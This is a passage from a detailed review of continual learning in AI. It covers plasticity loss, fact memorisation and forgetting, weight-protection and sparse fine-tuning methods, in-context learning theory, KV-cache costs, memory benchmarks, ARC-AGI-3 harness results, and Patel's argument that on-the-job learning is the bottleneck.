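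Dohare and colleagues saw a more dramatic failure in RL when they trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every attempt. The floor never changed, but the data did, because the robot's own behaviour kept changing.

Many units in the networks had become dormant, meaning they hardly ever produced an output, and others had become similar to each other. In common designs, a unit whose output is always zero also has a zero gradient, so ordinary training can't revive it. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives evidence that deep networks made only of linear units keep their plasticity, but such networks can represent only linear relationships.

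Dohare and colleagues' solution, continual backpropagation, resets a few little-used units during training. After each gradient step, it updates a usefulness score u for every unit:

u ← 0.99 × u + 0.01 × |h| × (sum of |outgoing weights|)

Here h is the unit's output. From time to time, the algorithm picks the unit with the lowest score, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the unit doesn't affect the network's output at first. It then protects the unit from replacement for a set number of updates, because a new unit would otherwise have the lowest score and be replaced again immediately. In the experiment with 100 categories, the algorithm replaced about one of the last layer's 512 units every 200 updates.

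Continual backpropagation eliminated the loss of plasticity in both image experiments. It worked well on the walking task when combined with a little weight decay. Weight decay alone also helped considerably, and let networks keep improving on the paired photographs for at least 5,000 tasks.

These experiments don't solve forgetting, because they either didn't consider performance on old tasks or kept training on them. They also didn't include language models, because a systematic study would have cost too much. Dohare and colleagues note that plasticity loss may not occur over a small number of tasks. It may therefore matter little for a model that receives a few updates, but a great deal for one that learns throughout years of use.

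### Reinforcement learning from a live stream

Programs that learn to play games usually store up to a million past moves in a buffer and train on random batches from it. A common method trains a network to estimate q, the total future reward from taking an action. When action a in situation s earns reward r and leads to situation s′, the error in the estimate is

δ = r + γ × max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a)

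The maximum is over the possible next actions a′, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because the target includes the network's own estimate for the next situation, a bad update can distort later targets. It can also lead the program to choose worse actions and collect worse data.

In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024) cut the data buffers of three standard algorithms to a single move and ran them on 58 Atari games or 50 simulated control tasks. Even with the best of 30 settings for each task, the algorithms' median performance stayed close to random play. Older algorithms designed for live streams also failed when they used deep networks. Small and medium-sized buffers did not fix the problem.

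Elsayed and colleagues got around this "stream barrier" with a set of changes called Stream-X. It rescales inputs and rewards to a standard range, and does the same for the signals inside the network. It also starts the network with few connections, so that early updates interfere less with each other. Finally, it limits how far any one experience can move a weight w. If u is the proposed change to that weight, the update is

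v ← max(β × v, |u|)
w ← w + α × u / (v + ε)

The running maximum v jumps when a large change arrives, then decays at a rate set by β. Because v is never smaller than |u|, no weight can move by more than α in one step. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero.

With one set of settings per algorithm, Stream-X often matched algorithms that used a buffer. One version learned the video game Pong on a microcontroller with 512 kilobytes of memory, and its win rate rose from about 45% to 97%.

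A buffer can also hold outdated experience. In a version of the walking task where the floor switched between rough and slippery, a standard algorithm with a million stored steps collapsed after the first switch, while Stream-X recovered each time. Smaller buffers didn't restore the standard algorithm's performance, so old data can't be the whole explanation. *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay* (2017) had already found that buffers could be too large as well as too small.

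Stream-X learns online, but it isn't data-efficient. In the main comparison, each program trained on 200 million Atari frames, or about 39 days of continuous play. EfficientZero, which reuses stored experience, needed two hours of play.

### How often a language model has to see a fact

Gradient steps are small, so one exposure to a fact usually raises the probability of the right answer only slightly. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, found that the probability rises with each exposure and then partly falls back as training moves on to other text. Models forgot faster when their training data contained duplicates, and larger batches made them more resistant to forgetting.

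This is a problem for rare facts, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the model must raise the probability of the right answer from 1 in 10,000 to one half. The log-probability must rise by ln 5,000, or about 8.5. If each exposure adds 0.4, this takes 22 exposures. But if half of the accumulated gain fades before each new exposure, the total never exceeds 0.8, however many times the fact appears.

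Controlled studies have found a wide range in how many exposures a model needs to learn a fact. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) showed small models each fact 1,000 times and got almost perfect recall, as long as the model was large enough to hold all the facts. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), models with 360 million weights learned invented facts during pretraining. Their accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose steeply over the first 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000. *LMEnt* (2025) suggests that learning and forgetting also depend on when a fact appears in training and how the text refers to its subject.

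*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) found that repeating the same text improved performance up to about 20 exposures, after which the models overfitted and got sharply worse. Using nine paraphrases extended the improvement to about 40 exposures, but only in models with at least 7 billion weights. These counts are much lower than 1,000, but the studies used different models, tests and amounts of surrounding text, so the results don't give a single figure for how many exposures a fact needs.

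A model may be able to repeat a fact but not use it. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, such as that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked questions that required applying the facts, such as whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Models trained repeatedly on the same statement could often state the fact but failed to answer the question. Eight times more training on the statement did not consistently improve answers to such questions.

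Training on 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences, largely fixed this. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote the examples, so a person could supply a fact in one sentence, but the learner still needed many examples to learn it.

O'Neill and colleagues then taught the model twenty facts, one after another. At the end, it correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen if it had learned them all from repeated statements, and 46% if it had learned them from varied examples. To find out why, they taught it one fact and then ten others. It correctly answered 8–9% of questions about the first fact if it had learned the later ten from repeated statements, and 44–48% if it had learned them from varied examples. How it had learned the first fact made little difference. The varied examples also changed the weights less overall, which may partly explain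 why the model forgot less.

Much of the forgotten material was still in the weights, but the model had partly lost the link between a question and the right memory. For facts that the model could no longer use at all, the log-probability of the original statement typically kept 69% of its increase from training. About two-thirds of the wrong answers about these facts included part of a fact the model had learned later.

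*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) suggests that memorising can still be a useful first step towards generalising. Models that memorised facts and then trained on varied prompts generalised better than models that only memorised.

### Rehearsing old lessons and protecting old weights

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data, as in the alternating steps that moved the two-weight model towards (1, −1). It resembles a process described by an influential neuroscience theory, in which the hippocampus reactivates recent memories so that the neocortex can learn them gradually. But Elsayed and colleagues point out that brains store transformed versions of experience, while replay usually keeps literal copies.

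Replay works well, but *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) objects that the amount to rehearse keeps growing. If a model reviewed every earlier lesson once whenever it learned a new one, learning a thousand lessons would take about half a million reviews. Reviewing only a sample takes less computation but protects each lesson less. The developer also has to keep the old data, and a language model may need to rehearse data from several stages of training.

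Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, protects the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. It adds a penalty to the new loss:

L_new(θ) + (λ/2) × Σᵢ Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

The values θᵢ* are the weights after the old task, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how much the old answers depend on weight i. It is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the model's answers on old data. The penalty approximates the curvature that caused the damage in the two-weight example.

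In that example, the old answer depended on w₁ and not on w₂, so F is (1, 0). The penalty holds w₁ near 1 and leaves w₂ free. Repeated steps on the new example then move the weights to (1, −1), which gives the right answer to both examples without rehearsal.

In a large network, however, two weights may be safe to change together but not separately. EWC can't represent this, because it assigns each weight its own penalty. It also has to store an old value and an importance score for every weight. As tasks accumulate, fewer weights remain free to change.

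### Changing fewer weights

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition called an adapter. It replaces a layer's weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are much thinner matrices. For a W with 4,096 rows and columns, a typical adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable weights, compared with 16.8 million in W. Developers can remove the adapter to restore the original model.

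The small number of trainable weights also limits how much the model can learn. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning but also learns less. Reducing the overlap between successive adapters may not help much either. O'Neill and colleagues penalised overlap between the adapters for different facts, which reduced it by more than half. Accuracy on earlier facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, a difference too small to show a clear benefit.

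Sparse memory fine-tuning goes further in separating new knowledge from old. Lin and colleagues replaced part of one layer in a language model with a table of a million memory slots, of which each token uses only a few. When new text arrives, the software counts how often the text uses each slot and compares this with 1,000 batches of ordinary pretraining text:

score = (slot's share of uses in the new text) × log[1,001 / (ordinary batches that use the slot + 1)]

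A slot that appears in every ordinary batch probably holds something general, such as grammar, and it scores 0 because log 1 = 0. The method updates only the highest-scoring slots (500 in the main test on single facts) and freezes everything else. Like the hippocampus, it stores new material with relatively little overlap.

The researchers taught a model with 1.3 billion weights a sequence of 1,000 trivia facts and tested it on questions about other subjects. Its score on those questions fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning, which learned the new facts at least as well as the other two methods. The choice of which slots to update was essential, because updating every slot that the new text used still caused catastrophic forgetting.

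The method learned each fact from a batch of 64 filled with paraphrases of it, rather than from a single example. It also requires a model with memory slots. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added such slots to already pretrained models and again found little forgetting, while full fine-tuning severely damaged the models' mathematical reasoning.

### Training on the model's own answers

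The remedies so far use old data or restrict which weights can change. Another is to train on outputs that are already close to what the model would produce. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al.) compared ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples with on-policy RL, which trains on the model's own attempts. The models had 3 billion weights and were trained on maths, science questions and the use of software tools. At similar performance on the new task, RL left older abilities almost unchanged, while fine-tuning damaged them considerably.

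Most tasks have many correct answers. Fine-tuning pushes the model towards the exact wording of the examples, even if the model would hardly ever write that way, whereas RL reinforces correct answers that the model already gives. The researchers measured how far each model had moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over prompts x from the new task:

KL = Σ_y π₀(y | x) × log[π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)]

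Here π₀(y | x) is the original model's probability of giving answer y, and π(y | x) is the trained model's. In a small test with images, KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the weight changes, weighted by the Fisher information that EWC uses, accounted for only 58%. In language models, KL accounted for 71%.

RL isn't necessary to reduce forgetting. In the image test, the researchers calculated which correct labels would change the model least, and fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. They don't know why a larger KL divergence on the new task damages old abilities, or whether the relationship holds in the largest models.

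However, RL is poorly suited to learning from a single correction, because a model that never generates the answer that Zorvathine melts when cooled will never receive a reward for it.

Self-distillation avoids this by putting the new information in the context during training. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both student and teacher. The student is given only a question and generates an answer. The teacher also has a worked example or source text in its context, and it assigns a probability to every possible token at each point in the student's answer. The update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so every token provides feedback and no verifier is needed.

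A model trained this way learned three skills in sequence without losing the earlier ones, while ordinary fine-tuning made each skill decline once training moved to the next. The researchers also taught a model about natural disasters from 2025, which had happened after its pretraining:

| Method | Direct questions, all details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
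| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Original model with the right article in its context | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and four times as long. It depends on the teacher making good use of its context, and it did worse than fine-tuning with a model of 3 billion weights. Some forgetting also remained. Students sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text", even though they had not been given a text.

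O'Neill and colleagues got less encouraging results when facts arrived one at a time. After twenty facts, models trained by self-distillation on their own answers got 27–31% of questions about the earlier facts right, compared with 13% for self-distillation on answers the teacher had written in advance and 46% for ordinary fine-tuning on varied examples. The two studies are hard to compare directly because the disaster articles formed a single collection, while O'Neill and colleagues taught a fairly small model facts that came in separate updates and contradicted its existing knowledge.

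Even with the best method in O'Neill's comparison, training on twenty facts lowered the model's average score on a set of general tests, including mathematics, from 81% to 62%. The trained model scored about 46% on questions that required applying or combining the earlier facts. The original model answered 83% of such questions correctly when it was given an invented fact in its prompt, without any training.

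## Learning within the context window and from saved notes

Whatever O'Neill's original model learned from a fact in its prompt existed only in the computation it ran on that prompt.

### How a frozen model learns from its input

Most language models are transformers, which pass information between tokens through a mechanism called attention. In each layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each of them a list of numbers. It compares the latest token's query q with the keys k of the tokens so far and adds up their values v, giving more weight to closer matches:

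output = Σⱼ aⱼ × vⱼ, with aⱼ proportional to exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the length of a key. When the bookkeeping model processes "use the delivery date for this supplier", it computes keys and values for that sentence. When it reaches the date field of a later invoice, its query can match those keys, and the values then push the prediction towards the delivery date. This is one-shot learning, because a single sentence changes what the model does next. The software discards the keys and values after the session, and to recover them it must run the model over the same text again.

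Attention explains how the sentence reaches the prediction, but not why training on next-token prediction should produce a model that can pick up a new rule from examples. One account is that the model approximates Bayesian inference. To predict varied text well, it has to work out what kind of text it is reading, and examples in a prompt are evidence about the rule behind them:

P(rule | examples) ∝ P(rule) × P(examples | rule)

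Suppose the model starts with a 90% probability that clerks use the printed date and 10% that they use the delivery date. It then sees one finished entry that uses the delivery date, on an invoice where the two dates differ. If clerks follow their rule 99% of the time, the probability of the delivery-date rule becomes

(0.10 × 0.99) / (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.92

A second such entry raises it above 99.9%. Learning is fast here because the right rule was already among the model's candidates.

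*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) supported this account with small models trained on artificial documents, each generated from a hidden source. The models could learn from examples in a prompt even though such prompts looked unlike the training documents. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min et al., 2022) found that replacing the correct labels in a prompt's examples with random ones barely lowered accuracy on many classification tasks. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing the model which familiar task it faced.

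The other account is that pretraining builds a general learning algorithm into the weights, which runs on whatever is in the context. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on prompts containing examples of random linear functions. Given examples of a new function, the models predicted its values about as well as least squares, the standard statistical method.

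A short derivation shows how attention could do this. Take a linear model that predicts w · x, with w starting at zero, and examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). One gradient step on half the squared error gives w = η × Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, so the prediction for a new input x is

η × Σᵢ yᵢ × (xᵢ · x)

Attention without the exponential computes the same sum if x is the query, the xᵢ are the keys and the yᵢ are the values. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald et al., 2023) found that small models of this kind learned to do nearly the same calculation. A network can therefore carry out the equivalent of a gradient step without changing its weights.

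The accounts may each be right under different conditions. Raventós and colleagues (2023) varied the number of regression tasks in pretraining. With few tasks, their models behaved like a Bayesian estimator whose prior included only those tasks. Past a certain number, the models solved new tasks about as well as a standard regression method, which is also Bayesian but has a much broader prior. These results from small models may not apply to large ones trained on ordinary text. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023) cites a paper whose title includes the claim that language models "secretly perform gradient descent". If they did, learning from context should closely resemble fine-tuning, but it often doesn't.

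### The same information in the context and in the weights

A model fine-tuned on "B's mother is A" often can't answer "Who is A's son?", a failure that researchers call the reversal curse. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares giving a model the same information in its context and through fine-tuning, mainly using Gemini 1.5 Flash. One dataset described invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of a film called "A Journey Through Time". For some celebrities, the name always came before the description. The test then gave the description and asked the model to choose the right name from four.

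With the whole dataset in its context, the model got nearly everything right. After fine-tuning, it scored close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing. It always chose names that had followed a description during training, so it had learned from fine-tuning which names tend to come at the end. The model with the dataset in its context had an easier task, because it could find the description and copy the name next to it.

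Putting information in context also worked much better than fine-tuning for simple logical deductions, but its advantage was smaller with a large set of connected facts about made-up categories. There, fine-tuned models could reverse some relations, perhaps because other facts supported the same conclusion. When the only information about a category was the larger category it belonged to, context helped very little.

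Lampinen and colleagues largely fixed the problems with fine-tuning by prompting a model, with the training data in its context, to write rephrasings, reversals and inferences, then fine-tuning on those as well. This often worked better than learning from context. O'Neill's varied examples worked in a similar way.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compared the two methods on a different task, learning artificial languages in which a hidden grammar generates strings of symbols such as digits. They gave 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, up to 1,024 example strings and checked whether each model gave new grammatical strings a higher probability than strings with small errors. Fine-tuning usually did better on the language the examples came from, and the two methods did equally well on other, related languages.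 How well in-context learning worked also depended heavily on the size of the model and on which tokens made up the language.

Fine-tuning made up to 50 passes over the strings, which probably helps when the task is to absorb statistical patterns. In-context learning does better at reversing a fact, which requires using a single statement flexibly. Ghosh and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the two methods gave to individual strings. These were similar while the models had only partly learned a language, but diverged as the models improved. This is some evidence that in-context learning is not just fine-tuning in another form, at least in models of this size.

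### Learning a whole new domain from a document

Real work often requires learning more than a fact or a pattern from context. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,899 tasks based on 500 contexts written by experts. The contexts contain material that models were unlikely to know, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for a fictional fleet of drones. One model solved under 1% of the tasks without the contexts, so nearly all of a model's score depends on what it reads in them.

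GPT-5.1, the best of ten models, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and the average across models was 17.2%. A solution had to meet every requirement of its task, and tasks had 16.6 requirements on average. If a model had a 92% chance of meeting each requirement independently, it would meet all of them only about 25% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, but a model could score this low and still have learned most of the material.

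In one failure involving the drone manual, a user demanded an urgent delivery of hazardous goods using a function that would override the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, because the manual contained no such function. But the alternative it wrote left out the compulsory airspace request and didn't specify which drone to use or where to send it. GPT-5.1 ignored something in the context in 55% of its failures and misused something in the context in 61%, and many failures involved both.

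All models did worse when they had to infer a law from data than when the context stated the rule. They averaged 11.8% on tasks that required such discovery or the simulation of an unfamiliar system. GPT-5.2 scored 18.1% overall, lower than its predecessor, so a newer model isn't always better at learning from context.

These models date from late 2025. BestHub's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life?* reports that GPT-5.5 led with 22.2% on a later test built from messy everyday records, such as game logs and personal tracking data. In *CLBench-V*, which adds images, the best of six recent models scored 0.28 out of 1. The tests differ too much to show a trend over time, but they suggest the problem isn't limited to one set of documents.

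### What it costs to keep everything in context

To avoid computing old keys and values again for every new token, the software stores them in what engineers call the KV cache. Take a model with 80 layers and, in each layer, 8 sets of keys and values with 128 numbers per key or value. At 2 bytes per number, each token takes up

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

or about 0.33 MB. The first 2 is there because the software stores both a key and a value. A context of 128,000 tokens then needs about 42 GB.

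In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel considers whether a model could keep an employee's first six months at work in its context. Six months of 40-hour weeks is about 1,040 hours. At 2,000 words an hour, that is 2.1 million words, or roughly 2.8 million tokens, and the cache would take up about 910 GB. An H100, a common AI chip, has 80 GB of memory, so one worker's cache would need twelve of them, not counting the memory for the model itself. The model would also have to use the whole cache to generate each new token. Patel objects that a cache that keeps growing doesn't scale, and that people appear to compress what they learn in ways that help them generalise.

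Even a much shorter context takes up a lot of a chip's capacity. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) measured how many tokens per second one H100 could produce with an 8-billion-weight Llama model. Going from a context of 1,000 tokens to one of 120,000 cut the peak rate by a factor of 77, mostly because the chip had room for fewer users at once.

Models also tend to use long contexts less well than short ones. In Dou and colleagues' tests, every model's success fell as length increased, most steeply for Claude Opus 4.5. Longer documents may contain harder tasks, so length may not be the only cause. But Lampinen and colleagues noticed interference in long contexts, and gave the model only an eighth of the documents from their largest datasets. Patel quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that performance may drop when developers train a model on short contexts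 and then run it on long ones.

Software can shorten a context by cutting it off, summarising it, or dropping keys and values that seem unimportant from the cache. In tests by Eyuboglu and colleagues, quality fell quickly once these methods had shrunk the cache by more than half. The researchers instead train a small cache, which they call a cartridge, to stand in for the full one. Training adjusts only the cartridge's keys and values and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

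The simplest way is to train the cartridge to predict the document's own text. This reproduced the document almost perfectly with 107 times less memory, but the model then did badly on other kinds of question. So the researchers had the model read short pieces of the document, ask itself questions about them and write the answers. For each such conversation x about a piece c, they trained the cartridge Z to minimise

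Σᵢ KL( P(next token | c, x up to i) ‖ P_Z(next token | x up to i) )

The first distribution comes from the model with the piece in its context, and the second comes from the model with only the cartridge. This method uses the same idea as self-distillation, with a small cache as the student.

Cartridges matched ordinary in-context learning while using 38.6 times less memory on average. They also worked for a document longer than the model's context window. A Llama model with a 128,000-token window used a cartridge made from a 484,000-token textbook to translate from Kalamang, a language with few speakers. It did clearly better than the same model given as much of the textbook as would fit.

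At the same ratio, six months of work would shrink from 910 GB to about 24 GB, though the researchers tested no document anywhere near that long. A cartridge must also be trained, which took about half an hour on eight H100s for the 8-billion-weight model. That is reasonable for a manual that thousands of people consult, but not for a correction that the bookkeeper needs on the next invoice. But a cartridge did little damage to the model's other knowledge. As the researchers enlarged it, the model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 54.7% to 54.3%, whereas storing the document in LoRA adapters of growing size lowered the score to 45.3%.

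### Notes, skill files and retrieval

Most current products avoid the problem by saving a small part of what happened and retrieving it when it seems useful. A note may record one fact, while a skill file holds instructions for a type of task, sometimes with code. In a common form of retrieval, software turns each note into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the new request, and adds the notes closest to the request to the context. The supervisor's correction then takes up a few dozen tokens on Tuesday instead of a whole day's conversation. But a person or the software has to decide on Monday to save the correction, and the search has to find the note on Tuesday.

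Preparing such files can involve practice as well as summarising. *From Context to Skills* (2026) turns one context into skills through a process that includes five rounds of self-play, with five practice tasks in each.

Many tests of memory check only whether a system can find old information. *Continual Learning Exam* points out that benchmarks such as LoCoMo ask questions about past conversations and don't check whether the memory helps with later work. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests this with six series of tasks in which earlier experience should help later on. In one, the system plays 120 hands of poker against an opponent with fixed weaknesses. In another, it answers questions about an unfamiliar database whose structure changes during the series, so old notes can become wrong.

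The researchers measured both reward, which is performance compared with a fixed baseline, and gain, which compares each system with a version of itself that forgets everything between tasks. On both scales, 1 corresponds to a reference ceiling. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page gives these results for four ways of using GPT-5.4:

| What the system keeps | Reward | Gain | Cost |
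|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier experience in the context | 0.189 | 0.189 | $18.39 |
| Mem0, software that stores and retrieves memories | 0.148 | 0.224 | $18.34 |
| A notepad that the model writes itself | 0.104 | 0.156 | $14.28 |
| ACE, which maintains a growing set of written strategies | 0.066 | 0.077 | $62.75 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems, and it did earn more reward. However, Mem0 showed a larger gain over a version of itself that forgets everything. That version apparently started from a lower level, so Mem0's memory may have helped more even though the whole system did worse. All the gains are small compared with what the tasks allow. Systems often drew too much from their latest observations or failed to use what they had learned earlier, and better storage doesn't fix either problem.

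### ARC-AGI-3

The clearest evidence of how much a model can learn within a session comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that ARC Prize released in March 2026. Players get no instructions and must work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Later levels build on earlier ones. People with no preparation solved all 135 games.

According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level at the launch was

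score = min(1, (human actions / AI actions)²)

The human action count came from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that finishes a level with twice as many actions scores 25%. ARC Prize planned to limit models to five times the human count, and a model that finished every level right at that limit would score 4%. The best model scored 0.37% at launch, or 0.50% according to ARC Prize's revised paper in April, so models were hardly finishing any levels.

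In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI examined the model's attempts and found that the harness was part of the problem (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the history once it exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises older material. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about one-sixth as many tokens.

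ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways in September. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, including retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on games that are not public, for different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
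|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model's weights were the same in both columns. At maximum effort, keeping more of the session raised the score by 36 points and cut the cost by a third. With the Provider Adapter, extra reasoning made almost no difference, perhaps because the model no longer had to reconstruct what it had already worked out. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of retained reasoning from that of compaction.

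Astra still made considerable progress using its own notes. It invented a compact notation for each game, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for a player's position and state. In a separate test that allowed it to run code, it wrote small programs for individual games, including a maze solver and a model of moving guards.

The gap between the harnesses also makes it easy to exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, the increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large for two months. Chollet, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, considers general-purpose settings fair as long as they are open to all customers and the developer didn't design them for the benchmark.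 The second condition matters because a harness with built-in knowledge of a game can supply what the model would otherwise have to learn. In an earlier test with a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more action-efficient than AI. Counting only experience within the game, Astra learned more data-efficiently than the median successful player.

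That measure doesn't account for what a model practised beforehand. ARC-AGI-3's format became public in March, and developers could have trained later models on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a check on this with Witness, a private set of puzzle games. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, but it improved much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The creator of Witness thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show whether Anthropic did this.

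If Astra had similar training, some of its apparent learning came from the priors in Chollet's formula. It still could learn how each game worked only by playing it. The games are also short and follow fixed rules. ARC Prize's human testers attempted about nine in a 90-minute session, so each game tests what a person can learn in roughly ten minutes.

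## Whether greater capability makes better learning unnecessary

A new employee usually has months to learn a job and gets much of their feedback from colleagues and customers. Some researchers think AI models can't learn such jobs without better learning methods, while others expect existing methods to make models so capable that their weakness at learning won't matter.

### The bottleneck argument

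Patel is the best-known advocate of the view that learning is the bottleneck. His case comes down to this argument:

1. Many valuable skills depend on feedback that is particular to one workplace, rare, or slow to arrive.
2. Nobody can produce such feedback in bulk.
3. Current training methods need feedback in bulk.
4. Current training therefore can't give a model these skills, however capable it is at other things.

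The conclusion follows only if the model can't acquire the missing skill well enough in other ways. Training on other tasks might carry over to it, or the model might pick it up within a session, where it can learn from little experience. Most of the disagreement is about whether either of these is good enough.

Patel made an early version of the argument in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (June 2025). He had spent over a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks, and prompting did not make them improve the way his human editors had. He compared prompting to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. He predicted that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

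In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel described a dinner with a biologist whose work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher at the table said a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, because each lab prepares its slides differently and a worker makes a hundred such judgements a day, so building a training pipeline for each one would not be worthwhile.

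AI companies were paying for training environments that teach models to use web browsers and Excel. In the same essay, Patel argued that this spending is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't. But a company that expects models to learn on the job in three years still has good reason to sell a better Excel assistant now. Teaching a skill once and sharing it among all copies of a model is also cheaper than having each copy learn it. Patel accepts this for common tools, but says people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company.

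### Which domains a developer can replay

By June 2026, Patel had a more precise account of which skills are hard to train. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he asked why models had improved more slowly at using computers than at coding and mathematics, even though it is easy to check, for example, whether an order went through. He answered that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel from the same starting point.

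GRPO, a common RL method, shows why this matters. The software runs the model many times on one task and compares each score r with the group's average. In its simplest form, the update strengthens attempt i in proportion to

Aᵢ = rᵢ − average(r)

Suppose 1,000 copies of a coding agent try to add the same missing feature, each in an identical copy of the software, and 300 succeed. Each success gets a score of 0.7 and each failure gets −0.3. Since everything else was the same, the difference in outcome must come from what the agents did.

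A court case happens only once and gives one score. The average of one score is that score, so A is zero and the model learns nothing. Other RL methods compare the result with a prediction based on earlier cases, but those cases had different facts, judges and opponents.

Suppose a new way of opening an argument raises a lawyer's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement from wins and losses alone, at the usual level of statistical significance, the lawyer would need about 1,560 cases argued the new way and another 1,560 argued the old way. At twenty trials a year, that would take over 150 years. Real lawyers learn faster because they also hear the judge's reasons and see which witness the jury distrusted.

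| Work | Can a developer restart it from the same point? | Part that a developer can replay |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Yes, in copies of the software | Most of it |
| Using websites and office programs | Only in a copy of the site or program | More, as copies become cheaper to build |
| Litigation | No | Drafting documents, if someone can mark them |
| Running a business | No | Building financial models, for example |

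The boundary can also move. Amazon would block a thousand agents trying the same checkout, so developers build imitations of sites and programs for agents to practise on. Building them takes a lot of labour now, but Patel expects coding models to take over this work eventually, and agents to improve quickly at using computers once they do.

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, had already objected to Patel's pessimism about computer use. Patel had argued that an agent might work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had done a task correctly. Mowshowitz replied that a developer can divide a job such as preparing a tax return into small steps, most of them common and easy to check. This answer works well for taxes, where correct parts mostly add up to a correct return, but less well for a trial or a business, which can fail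 even when every step looks competent.

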